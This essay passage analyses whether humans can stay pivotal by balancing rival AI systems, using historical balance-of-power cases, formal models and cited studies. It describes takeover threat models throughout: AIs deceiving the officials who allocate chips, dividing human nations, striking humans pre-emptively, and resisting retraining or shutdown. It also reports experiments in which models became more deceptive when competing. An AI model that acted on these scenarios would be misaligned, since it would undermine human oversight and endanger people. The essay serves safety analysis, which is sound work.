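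They lean towards expecting one winner when there are only two AIs. An attacker may need only one software flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find nearly all of them. Larger investments could reverse this advantage, because a defender with enough resources can find and fix most of the flaws. Finding flaws early and shortening the lag therefore both help to preserve a standoff.

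Extra rivals also help preserve the standoff in this model, because the leader has to satisfy the inequality against each of them and divide its resources among several attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping AIs unsure of who is ahead, since an AI that might be second has less reason to expect an attack to succeed and more reason to prepare a defence.

That advice is hard for a balancer to follow, because it needs to know who is ahead and its actions would reveal this. The advice also seems to conflict with Fearon's finding that uncertainty about strength can cause wars. But that finding applies to rivals who can bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the rivals cannot, so uncertainty makes an attack look riskier.

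Bostrom's case for an eventual singleton rests partly on the long historical trend towards larger political units and on how the pace of progress could change. In an example from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), one project has a six-month lead. Its AI takes nine months to go from human level to a crossover point, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, before its rival reaches the crossover in month 15.

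Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree that the pace matters. In their model, a faster final stretch doesn't change the lag, the attack time or the defence time, so it doesn't affect who survives. They concede that this follows from treating each attack as either sure to succeed or sure to fail, whatever the two sides' relative strength.

Both positions can be right about different kinds of conflict. If a finished defence keeps out every attacker, as a complete repair of a software flaw might, the lag in days matters. If a much stronger attacker can break any defence, the ratio of strengths matters, and rapid growth turns a fixed lag into a larger ratio. A very capable leader might also prepare its attack faster, so Bostrom's point would still affect the inequality.

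Bostrom's example also depends on the final stretch being shorter than the leader's head start. If that stretch took two years instead of three months, the rival would have passed the crossover 18 months before the leader finished. Slow training runs, scarce chips and diminishing returns all lengthen the stretch, and close competition shortens the head start. These effects are the best reason to expect several survivors. A developer certain to lose the race might therefore still make a single winner less likely by racing, although the hurry could also make every system less safe.

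Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several surviving AIs to a single winner, though they worry that endless conflict among the AIs could make humans casualties. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values, a single winner has a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned, but a large population would include many aligned AIs that could speak up for humans. This argument assumes that the chances are largely independent. Today's models share mistakes, which gives some reason to doubt that.

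### How close the leading models are

Raman and colleagues found more developers coming close to the leader in quality, so current models do not suggest that any developer is pulling far ahead. A close field makes a lasting monopoly look unlikely if progress continues at its present pace, but it is weaker evidence about what happens if the pace changes. For example, a steady lag of three months could occur at any value of *p*, provided that the follower is on the same path as the leader. A rival model released in response to a new one was probably already in development when the new one came out, so a close race may owe little to copying or to any other force that helps whoever is behind. Two equally matched developers would also trade the lead by chance.

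The choice of scale adds to the difficulty. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks steady on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by their odds of winning. Likewise, a constant gap of a few points on the Epoch Capabilities Index could be a constant difference in ability or a constant ratio, which would have different consequences for anyone trying to stay pivotal. Published scores also leave out models that developers keep for their own research, where a self-reinforcing lead would begin.

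Such a lead would be hard to detect from early measurements in any case. In the first example, where A starts 10 per cent ahead, the ratio at time 0.1 is 1.095 if *p* is one half, 1.100 if *p* is 1 and 1.112 if *p* is 2. A test with a 1 per cent error could hardly distinguish these ratios.

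## What happened when states tried to keep rivals balanced

AI systems have competed with each other for only a few years, too short a time to show whether a close contest lasts. States have competed for thousands of years, usually with nobody above them to enforce their promises. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that power in such a system tends to return to balance, because states that want to survive will build up their own strength and combine against any state that threatens to dominate them. If the same were true of AI systems, the rivals would do much of the balancing themselves, leaving less for humans to do.

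### Eight systems outside modern Europe

Most of the evidence for Waltz's view came from Europe after about 1500. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) compared eight case studies from other times and places, covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), has a chapter on each case.

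| System | Period | Broad result |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated most of the region before it collapsed |
| Greece and Persia | 5th century BC | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Greek kingdoms and Rome | around 200 BC | Rome intervened and came to dominate |
| India | 600–232 BC | One kingdom, Magadha, grew into an empire |
| China | 656–221 BC | Qin conquered every rival |
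| Rome | Republic and Empire | Rome ruled the whole Mediterranean |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 AD | Aztec and Inca empires, then European ones |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 AD | China ranked above its neighbours |

Kaufman and colleagues classed a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it, even if some neighbours remained independent. Otherwise the Roman Empire would count as one competitor among many, because the Parthians and the larger German tribes stayed outside its control. They counted an action as balancing only if it was meant to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. A state that joined the strongest power against a local enemy was doing the opposite. The same test suits AI systems, since a system that helps the leader defeat a third rival does not help humans keep the deciding weight.

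Balancing could fail because each state preferred to let others oppose the leading state, or joined it for a share of the gains. States were often unsure which rival was the greatest threat, and weakening one leading state could clear the way for another. If rulers were good at governing conquered land, each victory could also make them stronger for the next war.

Expansion sometimes created new opponents, because a growing empire came into contact with peoples who had been outside the system. This happened in Europe too, where Russia and later the United States entered the system. AI systems that already operated worldwide would meet no such outsiders, although somebody might build a new AI system.

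Eight cases are a small sample, and they are not fully independent because two are about Rome. But they are enough to refute the claim that balance is normal everywhere.

Defenders of the theory can reply that Waltz was predicting an outcome, and that one determined opponent may be enough to restore a balance even if every other state stays out. This is a fair point about Europe but doesn't help much with cases that ended in domination. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that the strong version of the theory fails. A weaker version, in which states face pressure to balance but may not succeed, might hold.

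In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi suggests when that pressure should work. At first, a state that gains power becomes safer, because it can deter enemies and attract allies. Beyond a certain point, its allies desert it and its opponents mobilise, so more power makes it less safe. If it grows too strong for any coalition to defeat, the other states give up and side with it, and it becomes safe again.

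A fast-growing AI system might get through the dangerous middle stage before its rivals organise. Suppose the rivals begin to unite when the leading system has 30 per cent of total strength, and give up when it has 50 per cent. If their strength stays constant and the leader's doubles every year, they have about 15 months to organise, or about five weeks if it doubles every month.

### Why Qin won and Napoleon did not

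Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares ancient China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Both had independent states, frequent wars and shifting alliances, but only China ended up with one ruler.

For three centuries, no state in China managed to dominate the others. An alliance led by Qi stopped Chu in 656 BC, and Jin stopped it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 but then overextended itself, and a neighbour conquered it. Wei tried next and suffered two decisive defeats. But in 356 BC Qin, until then one of the weaker powers, began reforms that helped it conquer all its rivals within 135 years.

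According to Hui, states are hard to conquer because opponents combine against a conqueror and because expansion gets harder with distance and with every new population to control. A conqueror can overcome both obstacles, as Qin did, by dividing its opponents, using deception and brutality, and reforming itself to draw more strength from its own people.

Under the reforms, Qin chose officials for ability instead of birth, and its administration reached individual households. It granted land to registered men, taxed them heavily and conscripted them. Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of 161 wars involving great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those. It advanced in small steps, using each piece of captured land as a base for taking the next.

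Qin's victims formed alliances in response to only eight of its 51 attacks. Qin defeated or broke up five of these, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage. The six states that should have united also attacked each other in 27 of the 95 wars.

Qin made their cooperation even harder. In 312 BC it promised Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if it abandoned its alliance with Qi, then handed over six. After an allied army under a single commander defeated Qin in 247 BC, Qin bribed officials at the commander's court to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective one followed. An AI system could try something similar on the humans who decide which side to help, and it wouldn't have to deceive all of them.

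The other states also balanced against the wrong power. Qi was stronger than Qin until 288 BC, and Qin encouraged the alliance that crushed Qi in 284 BC. Qin became the obvious threat only then, when most of the others were already too weak to stop it. By 257 BC Qin held about half of all the territory, which is also the threshold in formal models of balance, and the remaining six states could no longer match it even together.

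European rulers were less effective conquerors. France and the Habsburgs, the leading rivals in the sixteenth century, hired mercenaries, borrowed on ruinous terms and sold public offices instead of building an administration that could tax and recruit directly. These methods supplied the next campaign but weakened the state. Armies mutinied when their pay was late, and victors often could not govern or profit from what they had won. The European balance therefore depended partly on the weakness of the rival states.

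The French Revolution abolished many of these arrangements and introduced conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit. By 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating the continent. But he relied on allies for about half of the 600,000 troops he sent against Russia in 1812, and those allies could desert him. Qin had sent an army of the same size against Chu, drawn entirely from its own population. The French reforms also alarmed everyone from the start, unlike Qin's, and Britain had the money to tempt France's allies away.

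If Hui is right, a balance is safer when conquest is unprofitable. An AI system might profit from conquest much faster than Qin did, because it could run copies of itself on captured chips without training officials or winning over a hostile population. But two cases that differ in so many ways can't show which mechanism mattered most. Hui also warns against treating the outcome as inevitable, since an alliance still beat Qin in 247 BC.

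### When one of three declines

A three-way standoff can break down because one party weakens, even if none has become unusually strong. Dylan Motin's *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* describes the race to seize a declining power's possessions. This happened four times across the two Chinese periods and the third case, the kingdoms of Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucids after Alexander the Great.

After a rebellion and the death of its king, Egypt tried to improve relations with both rivals, but they secretly agreed in 203 BC to divide its territory. In third-century China, the states of Shu and Wu had been allies against the stronger Wei for about forty years. When Wei invaded Shu in 263 AD, Wu made diversionary attacks. After these failed, Wu sent troops to seize Shu's eastern lands before Wei could get them. Wu had little choice, since whatever it left would strengthen Wei. But it gained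 too little to restore the balance, and it fell in 280.

This problem is difficult for humans if they have a strength of 2 and AI systems A and B have strengths of 5 and 4. If B collapses and its resources can be taken, humans have to secure at least 3.5 of its 4 units just to match A, so they would have to take over B's data centres much faster than A could. Supporting B before it collapsed would probably be easier. If humans were the ones in decline, A and B would each have reason to seize human resources before the other did, even if neither had planned to.

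The weakest power was not always the first to fall. Macedon was the weakest of the three Mediterranean kingdoms but the most secure, because the sea separated it from the other two. Shu did fall first, despite having mountains and an ally, because it wore itself out attacking a much stronger neighbour. In sixth-century China, the state that started out weakest reformed its army, took land from a collapsing rival and conquered the strongest.

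The three systems had nine major wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years. Motin compares this with one every 39 years in systems with more than three great powers and one every 35 years in systems with two. Another data set changes those two figures to 85 and 31 years. Nine wars are too few for a precise rate. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars and the strongest started two. The weakest started none, perhaps because it had the most to lose if either rival was destroyed.

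### Powers that kept others balanced

Qin itself had arguably once been a balancer. Jin and Chu both sought its support during their long rivalry, and it stopped Wu from conquering Chu. The table compares Qin with other powers that tried to keep two rivals in check, or that helped whichever side was losing.

| Power | Strength compared with the rivals | Protection by distance | What happened to it |
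|---|---|---|---|
| Qin, 632–505 BC | Weaker | Some, on the western edge | Later conquered them all |
| Athens, 353 BC | Similar | Little | Lost to a third power in 338 BC |
| Britain, 1701–1815 | Weaker on land, stronger at sea | The Channel | Became the leading world power |
| Kuwait, 1980–1988 | Much weaker | None | Iraq invaded it in 1990 |
| United States, 1982–1988 | Much stronger | An ocean | Fought Iraq in 1991 |
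| United States in Syria, from 2013 | Much stronger | An ocean | Drawn into another war there |

Humans trying to balance stronger AI systems would not be protected by distance, because those systems would run on the same networks and power grids that humans use. Of the powers in the table, only Kuwait was both weaker than the rivals and unprotected by distance.

A state that tries to keep its rivals balanced can watch the wrong ones, as Athens did. In 353 BC the orator Demosthenes urged the Athenians to protect the small city of Megalopolis from Sparta. He argued that Athens was safest while both Sparta and Thebes were weak, so it should not let either grow at the other's expense. Fiammenghi notes that many scholars consider the speech the first explicit statement of balance-of-power theory. The Athenians refused to help. Philip of Macedon was already expanding in the north at the time,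 and fifteen years later he defeated Athens and Thebes together. Humans who concentrated on two leading AI systems could likewise overlook a third.

### What let Britain play the part

For more than a century, Britain fought repeatedly to stop France from dominating Europe. It had a much smaller population than France and could not have won a land war alone. But with the Channel and a powerful navy, it could lose an ally, or even a whole coalition, without facing invasion. Several of the coalitions it led against revolutionary and Napoleonic France collapsed before the last ones succeeded. Humans who lost their only strong ally among the AI systems might not be able to try again.

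Britain also had money its allies needed. Its system of public credit let it borrow cheaply from its own citizens, while France was often short of cash. The money gave Britain great influence over armies it could not have raised itself. Humans who controlled chips or electricity might have similar influence over stronger AI systems, but only while those systems could not produce their own.

Other states rarely united against Britain, even when it was the strongest power at sea. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied alliances over five centuries and found that states often combined against a leading land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and states more often allied with it. Levy and Thompson suggest this is because sea powers want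 access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. This is worrying if the leading AI system behaves like a sea power. If it sold useful services and threatened nobody's borders, others might become its customers instead of opposing it as they would a system that seized territory.

Balancing was expensive. Britain paid its allies about £66 million between 1793 and 1815. Over the same period its national debt roughly tripled, to around twice the country's annual output, and the government introduced an income tax.

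Balancing also damaged Britain's reputation. In the War of the Spanish Succession, Britain fought alongside Austria and the Dutch to stop France and Spain from having closely linked rulers. In 1711 its candidate for the Spanish throne, Archduke Charles, unexpectedly inherited the Austrian lands. Adding Spain to them could have created another dominant power, which strengthened the case in London for ending the war. Britain made peace in 1713 while Austria fought on, and it abandoned the Catalans, who had fought for Charles with British encouragement. Leaving the war made sense for a state trying to preserve a balance, but it gave allies a reason to doubt Britain's later promises.

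Britain was not a neutral guardian of the balance either. Andersen's *Genealogy of the Balance of Power* traces the idea to England and treats it partly as rhetoric that people used to win arguments, so British statements about protecting the balance are weak evidence of motive. The balance also did not protect the people whom European powers conquered elsewhere. While European states remained independent, Britain and several of its rivals were conquering large parts of the rest of the world.

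### Arming both sides in the Iran-Iraq war

The American record supports only part of the common description of the Iran-Iraq War (1980–1988) as a stalemate that outsiders maintained on purpose.

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, but by the summer of 1982 Iran had driven it back and sent troops into Iraq. The United States then tried to keep Iraq from losing. It had already taken Iraq off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and it now supplied intelligence and credit. In an April 1984 directive, since declassified, the president told officials to plan how to avert an Iraqi collapse. American officials also said publicly that they didn't want either side to win. This is good evidence that the United States supported the losing side to prevent a decisive result.

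In 1985 and 1986, the same administration secretly sold Iran about 2,000 anti-tank missiles, along with parts for anti-aircraft missiles. Investigators found that its main aims were to free American hostages in Lebanon and to build ties with Iranian officials it thought were moderate. Part of the money went to rebels in Nicaragua. The sales are not evidence that the United States, which was also helping Iraq, was adjusting its help to keep the two sides even.

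That interpretation draws heavily on later commentary, including a remark attributed to former secretary of state Henry Kissinger that it was a pity both sides couldn't lose. The remark's origin is uncertain, and Kissinger no longer ran American foreign policy. Other countries had their own motives. China, for example, sold weapons to both sides, possibly just for profit.

The war ended with the border roughly where it had been. American help may have prevented an Iranian victory, although both countries were also exhausted. But Iraq came out of the war with a very large army and heavy debts, including billions of dollars borrowed from Kuwait, which had feared an Iranian victory. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

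Kuwait's experience is more relevant to humans than America's. The mistake of strengthening Iraq did not put the United States in serious danger, because it was far stronger than Iraq and thousands of miles away. Kuwait had helped Iraq when Iraq was the weaker side, as a balancer should, but could not defend itself when Iraq invaded. A coalition led by the United States freed Kuwait within seven months. Humans in Kuwait's position would need another AI system to rescue them, and might then be at the rescuer's mercy.

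### Luttwak's argument for a stalemate in Syria

In August 2013, the military strategist Edward Luttwak argued in the *New York Times* that the United States would lose if either side won the civil war in Syria. A victory for President Bashar al-Assad would strengthen his allies, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. A rebel victory might bring extremists linked to al-Qaeda to power. Luttwak therefore recommended an indefinite draw, in which the United States would arm the rebels when Assad's forces were gaining and stop when the rebels seemed to be winning. He called it tragic that this was the best option, but thought Syrians would suffer whichever side won.

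A balancer between AI systems would follow almost exactly this rule. Luttwak thought American policy already came close to it, but the government never made stalemate its stated aim. It called for a political settlement in which Assad would leave power. The CIA armed and trained some rebels from 2013, and President Trump ended that programme in 2017. Later events are therefore not a clean test of Luttwak's advice, but they reveal several difficulties with carrying it out.

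The extremist group Islamic State used the disorder of the war to take over much of eastern Syria, and in June 2014 it captured Mosul, Iraq's second city. By September the United States was bombing the group in Syria. The war had produced a third party that threatened American interests as well as both rivals, rather than keeping America's enemies occupied with each other as Luttwak had hoped. A prolonged conflict among AI systems might similarly allow a smaller system to become more powerful.

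Russia could also change the balance. It sent its air force to support Assad in September 2015, and his troops retook the rebel-held part of Aleppo in December 2016. To restore the balance, the United States would have had to give the rebels much more help and risk a clash with Russia. A human government that tried to even up a contest between AI systems could face the same problem if another government backed the stronger system.

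From 2020 the front lines hardly moved, and the war looked frozen. Then Russia became absorbed in its war in Ukraine, and Israel badly weakened Hezbollah. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by a group that had grown out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch launched an offensive, and on 8 December Assad fled. This was close to one of the two victories Luttwak had wanted to prevent, yet the group's leader visited the White House less than a year later. Luttwak may have misjudged how dangerous that victory would be to the United States. A balancer following his rule would have had only 11 days to notice that the rebels were winning and shift support to Assad, far fewer than the 40 days in the earlier control-loop example.

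## What a lasting contest costs and what could replace it

If the United States had managed to keep the war in Syria undecided, Syrians would have suffered most of the harm. Humans who kept a contest among AI systems undecided would live where it took place, so it would harm them even if the balancing worked.

### Restraints that slow a rival down

Many safety measures, such as waiting for human approval, testing a new version before using it or refusing to deceive people, slow an AI system down. In a close contest, even a slight restraint can decide who leads. In the earlier case, A and B each have a strength of 900 and humans have 10. If A alone accepts a restraint that reduces its strength by 2 per cent, it falls 18 behind B, which is more than humans can make up. B faces the same problem, so each has a reason to refuse.

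Humans could promise their support to whichever side accepts the restraint. But this works only if that side loses less from the restraint than the 10 units humans can add. A rule that slowed A and B equally would leave the gap between them unchanged, but someone would have to enforce it on both.

Language models tend to become less honest when they compete. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, one Llama and one Qwen, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote competing messages, the simulated people chose between them, and the model learned from the winners. After one kind of training, Llama's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version 56 per cent of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. Qwen, when trained for social media, won about 58 per cent of its comparisons,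 while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Instructions to stay truthful did not prevent these increases. Llama's social media posts were an exception, becoming more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models bid for a client's job. The client, another model, saw only what the bidders said about themselves. After a round, each model could review what had happened and rewrite its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent, although its ability to do the job had not changed. In a separate test where bidders could challenge each other's statements, at least 80 per cent of sessions still contained a falsehood.

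This is discouraging for anyone who expects rivals to keep each other honest, but the client could not check which bidder was telling the truth. If humans rewarded only what they could verify, the rivals would have less reason to lie, although humans may be able to verify less as AI systems become more capable.

### Damage to people outside the fight

An AI system that cares only about winning will ignore the harm it does to bystanders. Suppose system A could attack the power grid and weaken its rival B by 3 units while losing only 1 itself, because its data centres have backup generators. A gains from the attack even if humans lose 20 units through ruined food, closed hospitals and lost water supplies.

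Humans can impose such risks on each other too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a company that tries to shut down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit, while other people share the danger. The AI might retaliate against anyone it expects to take the company's side, which could mean all of humanity.

An undecided contest does not have to be a war. If two rival AI systems rely on the same networks and chip factories, wrecking these would hurt both, so the rivals may spare them without any formal agreement. This restraint would protect data centres better than farmland, which AI systems don't need. Humans could make the safety of farms and water supplies a condition of their support, for as long as the rivals wanted that support.

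### Why a rival might strike humans first

In the example where A, B and humans (H) have strengths of 5, 4 and 2, suppose A learns that humans are about to join B. Together they would have 6 and could beat A. To regain the lead, A would have to destroy slightly more than 1 unit of strength from either opponent. Humans are weaker than B and may be easier to attack. A therefore has reason to treat humans well while it hopes for their support, but to disable them once it expects to lose that support.

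Deceiving humans may take less effort than attacking them. If A convinced the officials who allocate chips that B was ahead, they would strengthen A while believing they were restoring the balance. Persuasion methods a model learns on simulated people can also work on real ones. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and the people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

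A balancer's one good answer to A's fear is that it never abandons a side permanently and will support A again as soon as A falls behind. If A trusts humans to follow this rule, it risks only its lead. B also has a selfish reason to defend humans, since without them it would have to face A alone.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest deterring AIs with a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked humanity. The loss might hurt AIs much more than humans, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. But people would not trigger the system if A had deceived them, and a false alarm would destroy much of what humans have to offer.

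### Effort spent on winning

Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Each does best by spending 25, so the contest uses up half the value of the prize. With *n* equal rivals, the total spending is

100 × (n − 1) / n

This comes to 75 with four rivals and 90 with ten. Adding rivals makes an outright win harder, but it may also leave less computing power and research for anything humans want.

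Whether the spending is wasted depends on how a rival wins. If two AI systems compete for customers by curing diseases, much of their effort benefits humans, but little of it does if they compete by finding flaws in each other's defences. The successful bidder in the experiment by Ying and colleagues falls in between, because it put its effort into pleasing the client without getting better at the work.

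### When humans are the divided side

Humans are divided too, so AI systems can play them against each other. Suppose the humans' combined strength of 2 is split equally between two countries. If both join B, they beat A by 6 to 5. If one joins each AI system, A wins by 6 to 5, and if one joins B while the other stays neutral, the result is a tie. A therefore needs to win over only one country, perhaps by offering it protection from the other.

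A conflict between AIs may start with humans. Salib and Goldstein note that if two hostile groups each align an AI to their own narrow interests, the AIs will be in conflict too. Neither group would then want to act as a balancer, because each would want its own AI to win.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models how division weakens people who face a common threat. In the model, a movement to stop AI from replacing human workers opposes the people and companies promoting that replacement. AI systems are not players in the model, although they could exploit the same weaknesses.

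The movement has *m* parts. Its opponents have *n* parts and *s* times the movement's total strength. The two sides fight a series of battles, in which a part's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The movement wins overall once its victories outnumber its defeats by *n*, and loses once its defeats outnumber its victories by *m*. Unless *x* is exactly 1, its chance of winning is

(1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ), where x = sm / n

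A united movement wins 60 per cent of the time against opponents who are four times as strong and divided into ten parts. This falls to 39 per cent if the movement splits in two, and to 8 per cent if it splits in three. But splitting into four parts helps against ten-part opponents of equal total strength, raising the movement's chance of winning from 90 to 97 per cent, because a united movement would be finished if it lost the first battle.

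Each member gives something up now for greater unity, and benefits in every later period if the movement wins. Any member can veto the change. In the example with stronger opponents, uniting two parts raises the chance of winning by about 21 percentage points. A member should therefore agree if the value of winning, with later benefits discounted, is more than about 4.7 times the value of what it gives up.

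Members will refuse if they care little about the future, underestimate the harm they face or expect to benefit from the other side's victory. They will also refuse if they think unity makes no difference, either because the threat is weak or because it is unbeatable. For example, someone who believes the opponents are 20 times as strong will think unity adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the chance of winning. An AI system that wanted to divide humans could encourage a different one of these attitudes in each country.

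Park and Tegmark's historical examples include Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796–97. With 38,000 troops, he separated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrian troops and defeated the two armies in turn. Their corporate examples include Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter organisation that packaging companies helped to create. Its campaigns blamed individuals for packaging waste, and they say this divided environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who wanted less packaging. These cases fit the argument but don't test it, because Park and Tegmark chose them as examples.

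When humans act as a balancer among AI systems, a single authority in charge of all human support could shift it quickly between them, but an AI system would then need to deceive or capture only that authority.

### Using the time to solve alignment

One way to end these burdens is to treat the standoff as a delay. If it has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. Mohseni wants humans to use that time to develop ways to verify alignment, enforce commitments and give AI systems goals that limited resources can satisfy.

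The contest itself may waste some of that time. Rivals that would lose by holding back will not pause for safety research, and a misaligned system has a reason to act before the research succeeds.

Even if alignment were solved, the contest could still end with a single winner. If humans could verify that one AI system was aligned and put all their support behind it, it might win outright, and everyone would then depend on whose interests it served. Giving the alignment method to every developer would spread power more widely, but existing misaligned systems would resist retraining, and countries with aligned AI systems could still fight each other.

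### Contracts and property for AI systems

Rivals might also stop trying to win if they could do better under shared laws. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems with roughly human-level power the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can.

Under current law, an AI belongs to its developer, who will want to switch off or retrain an AI that has goals of its own. The AI will want to prevent this. In Salib and Goldstein's game, humans and AIs each choose whether to launch an attack meant to disable the other permanently. The payoffs are illustrative.

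| What the two sides do | Without contract rights | With contract rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, through trade |

Without the rights, each side always does better by attacking. A side that attacks gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks too, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would give them 3,000 each.

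A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to punish it. A simple right not to be switched off would be hard for AIs to trust, because it benefits them only at humans' expense and humans would be tempted to withdraw it. Ordinary trades, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power, avoid both problems because both sides gain and a court can enforce the deal. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful attack.

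That total gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades is sufficient. If each year counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, one trade a day for ever is worth about 10,400. One trade a week is worth only about 1,480, so attacking would be worth more. The peaceful result also requires that neither side knows when the trading will end, but an AI might be able to predict when it will stop needing humans.

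Even when trade is worth more than attacking, a side that expects an attack should attack too. If peaceful trade is worth 5,500, attacking becomes the better choice once a side believes the chance of being attacked is above one third. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold rises to five sixths. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs the rights early, while they are still weak enough for humans to control. Humans would lose something by giving up that control, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

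An AI with property could buy the means to overpower everyone, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. They also oppose giving AIs broad rights to privacy or to copy themselves. Property makes such laws easier to enforce, because an AI that breaks them can lose what it owns.

They accept that the rights will not restrain an AI that needs nothing from humans and has nothing to fear from them. They expect such an AI to arrive later than many people think, because humans might remain useful even if AIs were better at every task. An AI short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it valued more. The arrangement would fail if the AI were short of energy, because humans need energy too and the AI would do better to seize it.

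Mohseni's condition on leverage still applies. An AI that does not fear humans has no selfish reason to trade land and energy worth 2 for maintenance worth 1.

### Who would enforce the rules

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, but several rival systems might enforce property law on each other even after humans had stopped being pivotal. Suppose systems A, B and C have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and humans own resources worth 3 that they can no longer use to fight. If A seized these resources, it would have 8, more than B and C's combined 7, so B and C would need to stop it. If humans owned only 1, A would reach 6, and B and C could safely let it happen. Human property is therefore safest when it is large enough that seizing it would make one system stronger than the others combined.

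This protection fails if the three AI systems settle with each other and take 1 unit each. Their strengths become 6, 5 and 4, and A still cannot beat B and C together. An AI might refuse to join in for fear of being the next target, but the three could agree to respect each other's property while denying humans the law's protection. Humans might be harder to exclude if they and the AIs owned shares in the same companies and relied on the same courts.

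A single AI enforcer would again leave humans dependent on whether it cared about them. Developers could instead build obedience to the law into every AI, which Mohseni regards as a form of alignment.

### Comparing the three aims

| Aim | How long humans must stay pivotal | What protects humans afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent standoff | For ever | Nothing |
| Bought time | Until they can align AI systems and verify the result | The AI systems' goals |
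| Enforceable rules | Until the rules can hold without human power | Whoever enforces them |

A permanent standoff is the hardest to justify, because humans would keep bearing the burden of the rivalry and a single failure could end their influence. A temporary standoff to gain time for alignment research is more plausible, but only if the research progresses faster than humans lose their leverage. Rules could give researchers more time. If both rivals had to pass the same safety tests, for example, neither would fall behind by accepting them.

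Humans should negotiate such rules while they still have leverage, as Mohseni advises for any commitment from AI. The rules might then outlast humans' ability to tip the contest. But if the AI systems enforcing the rules did not care about humans, the protection would last only while enforcement suited those systems.
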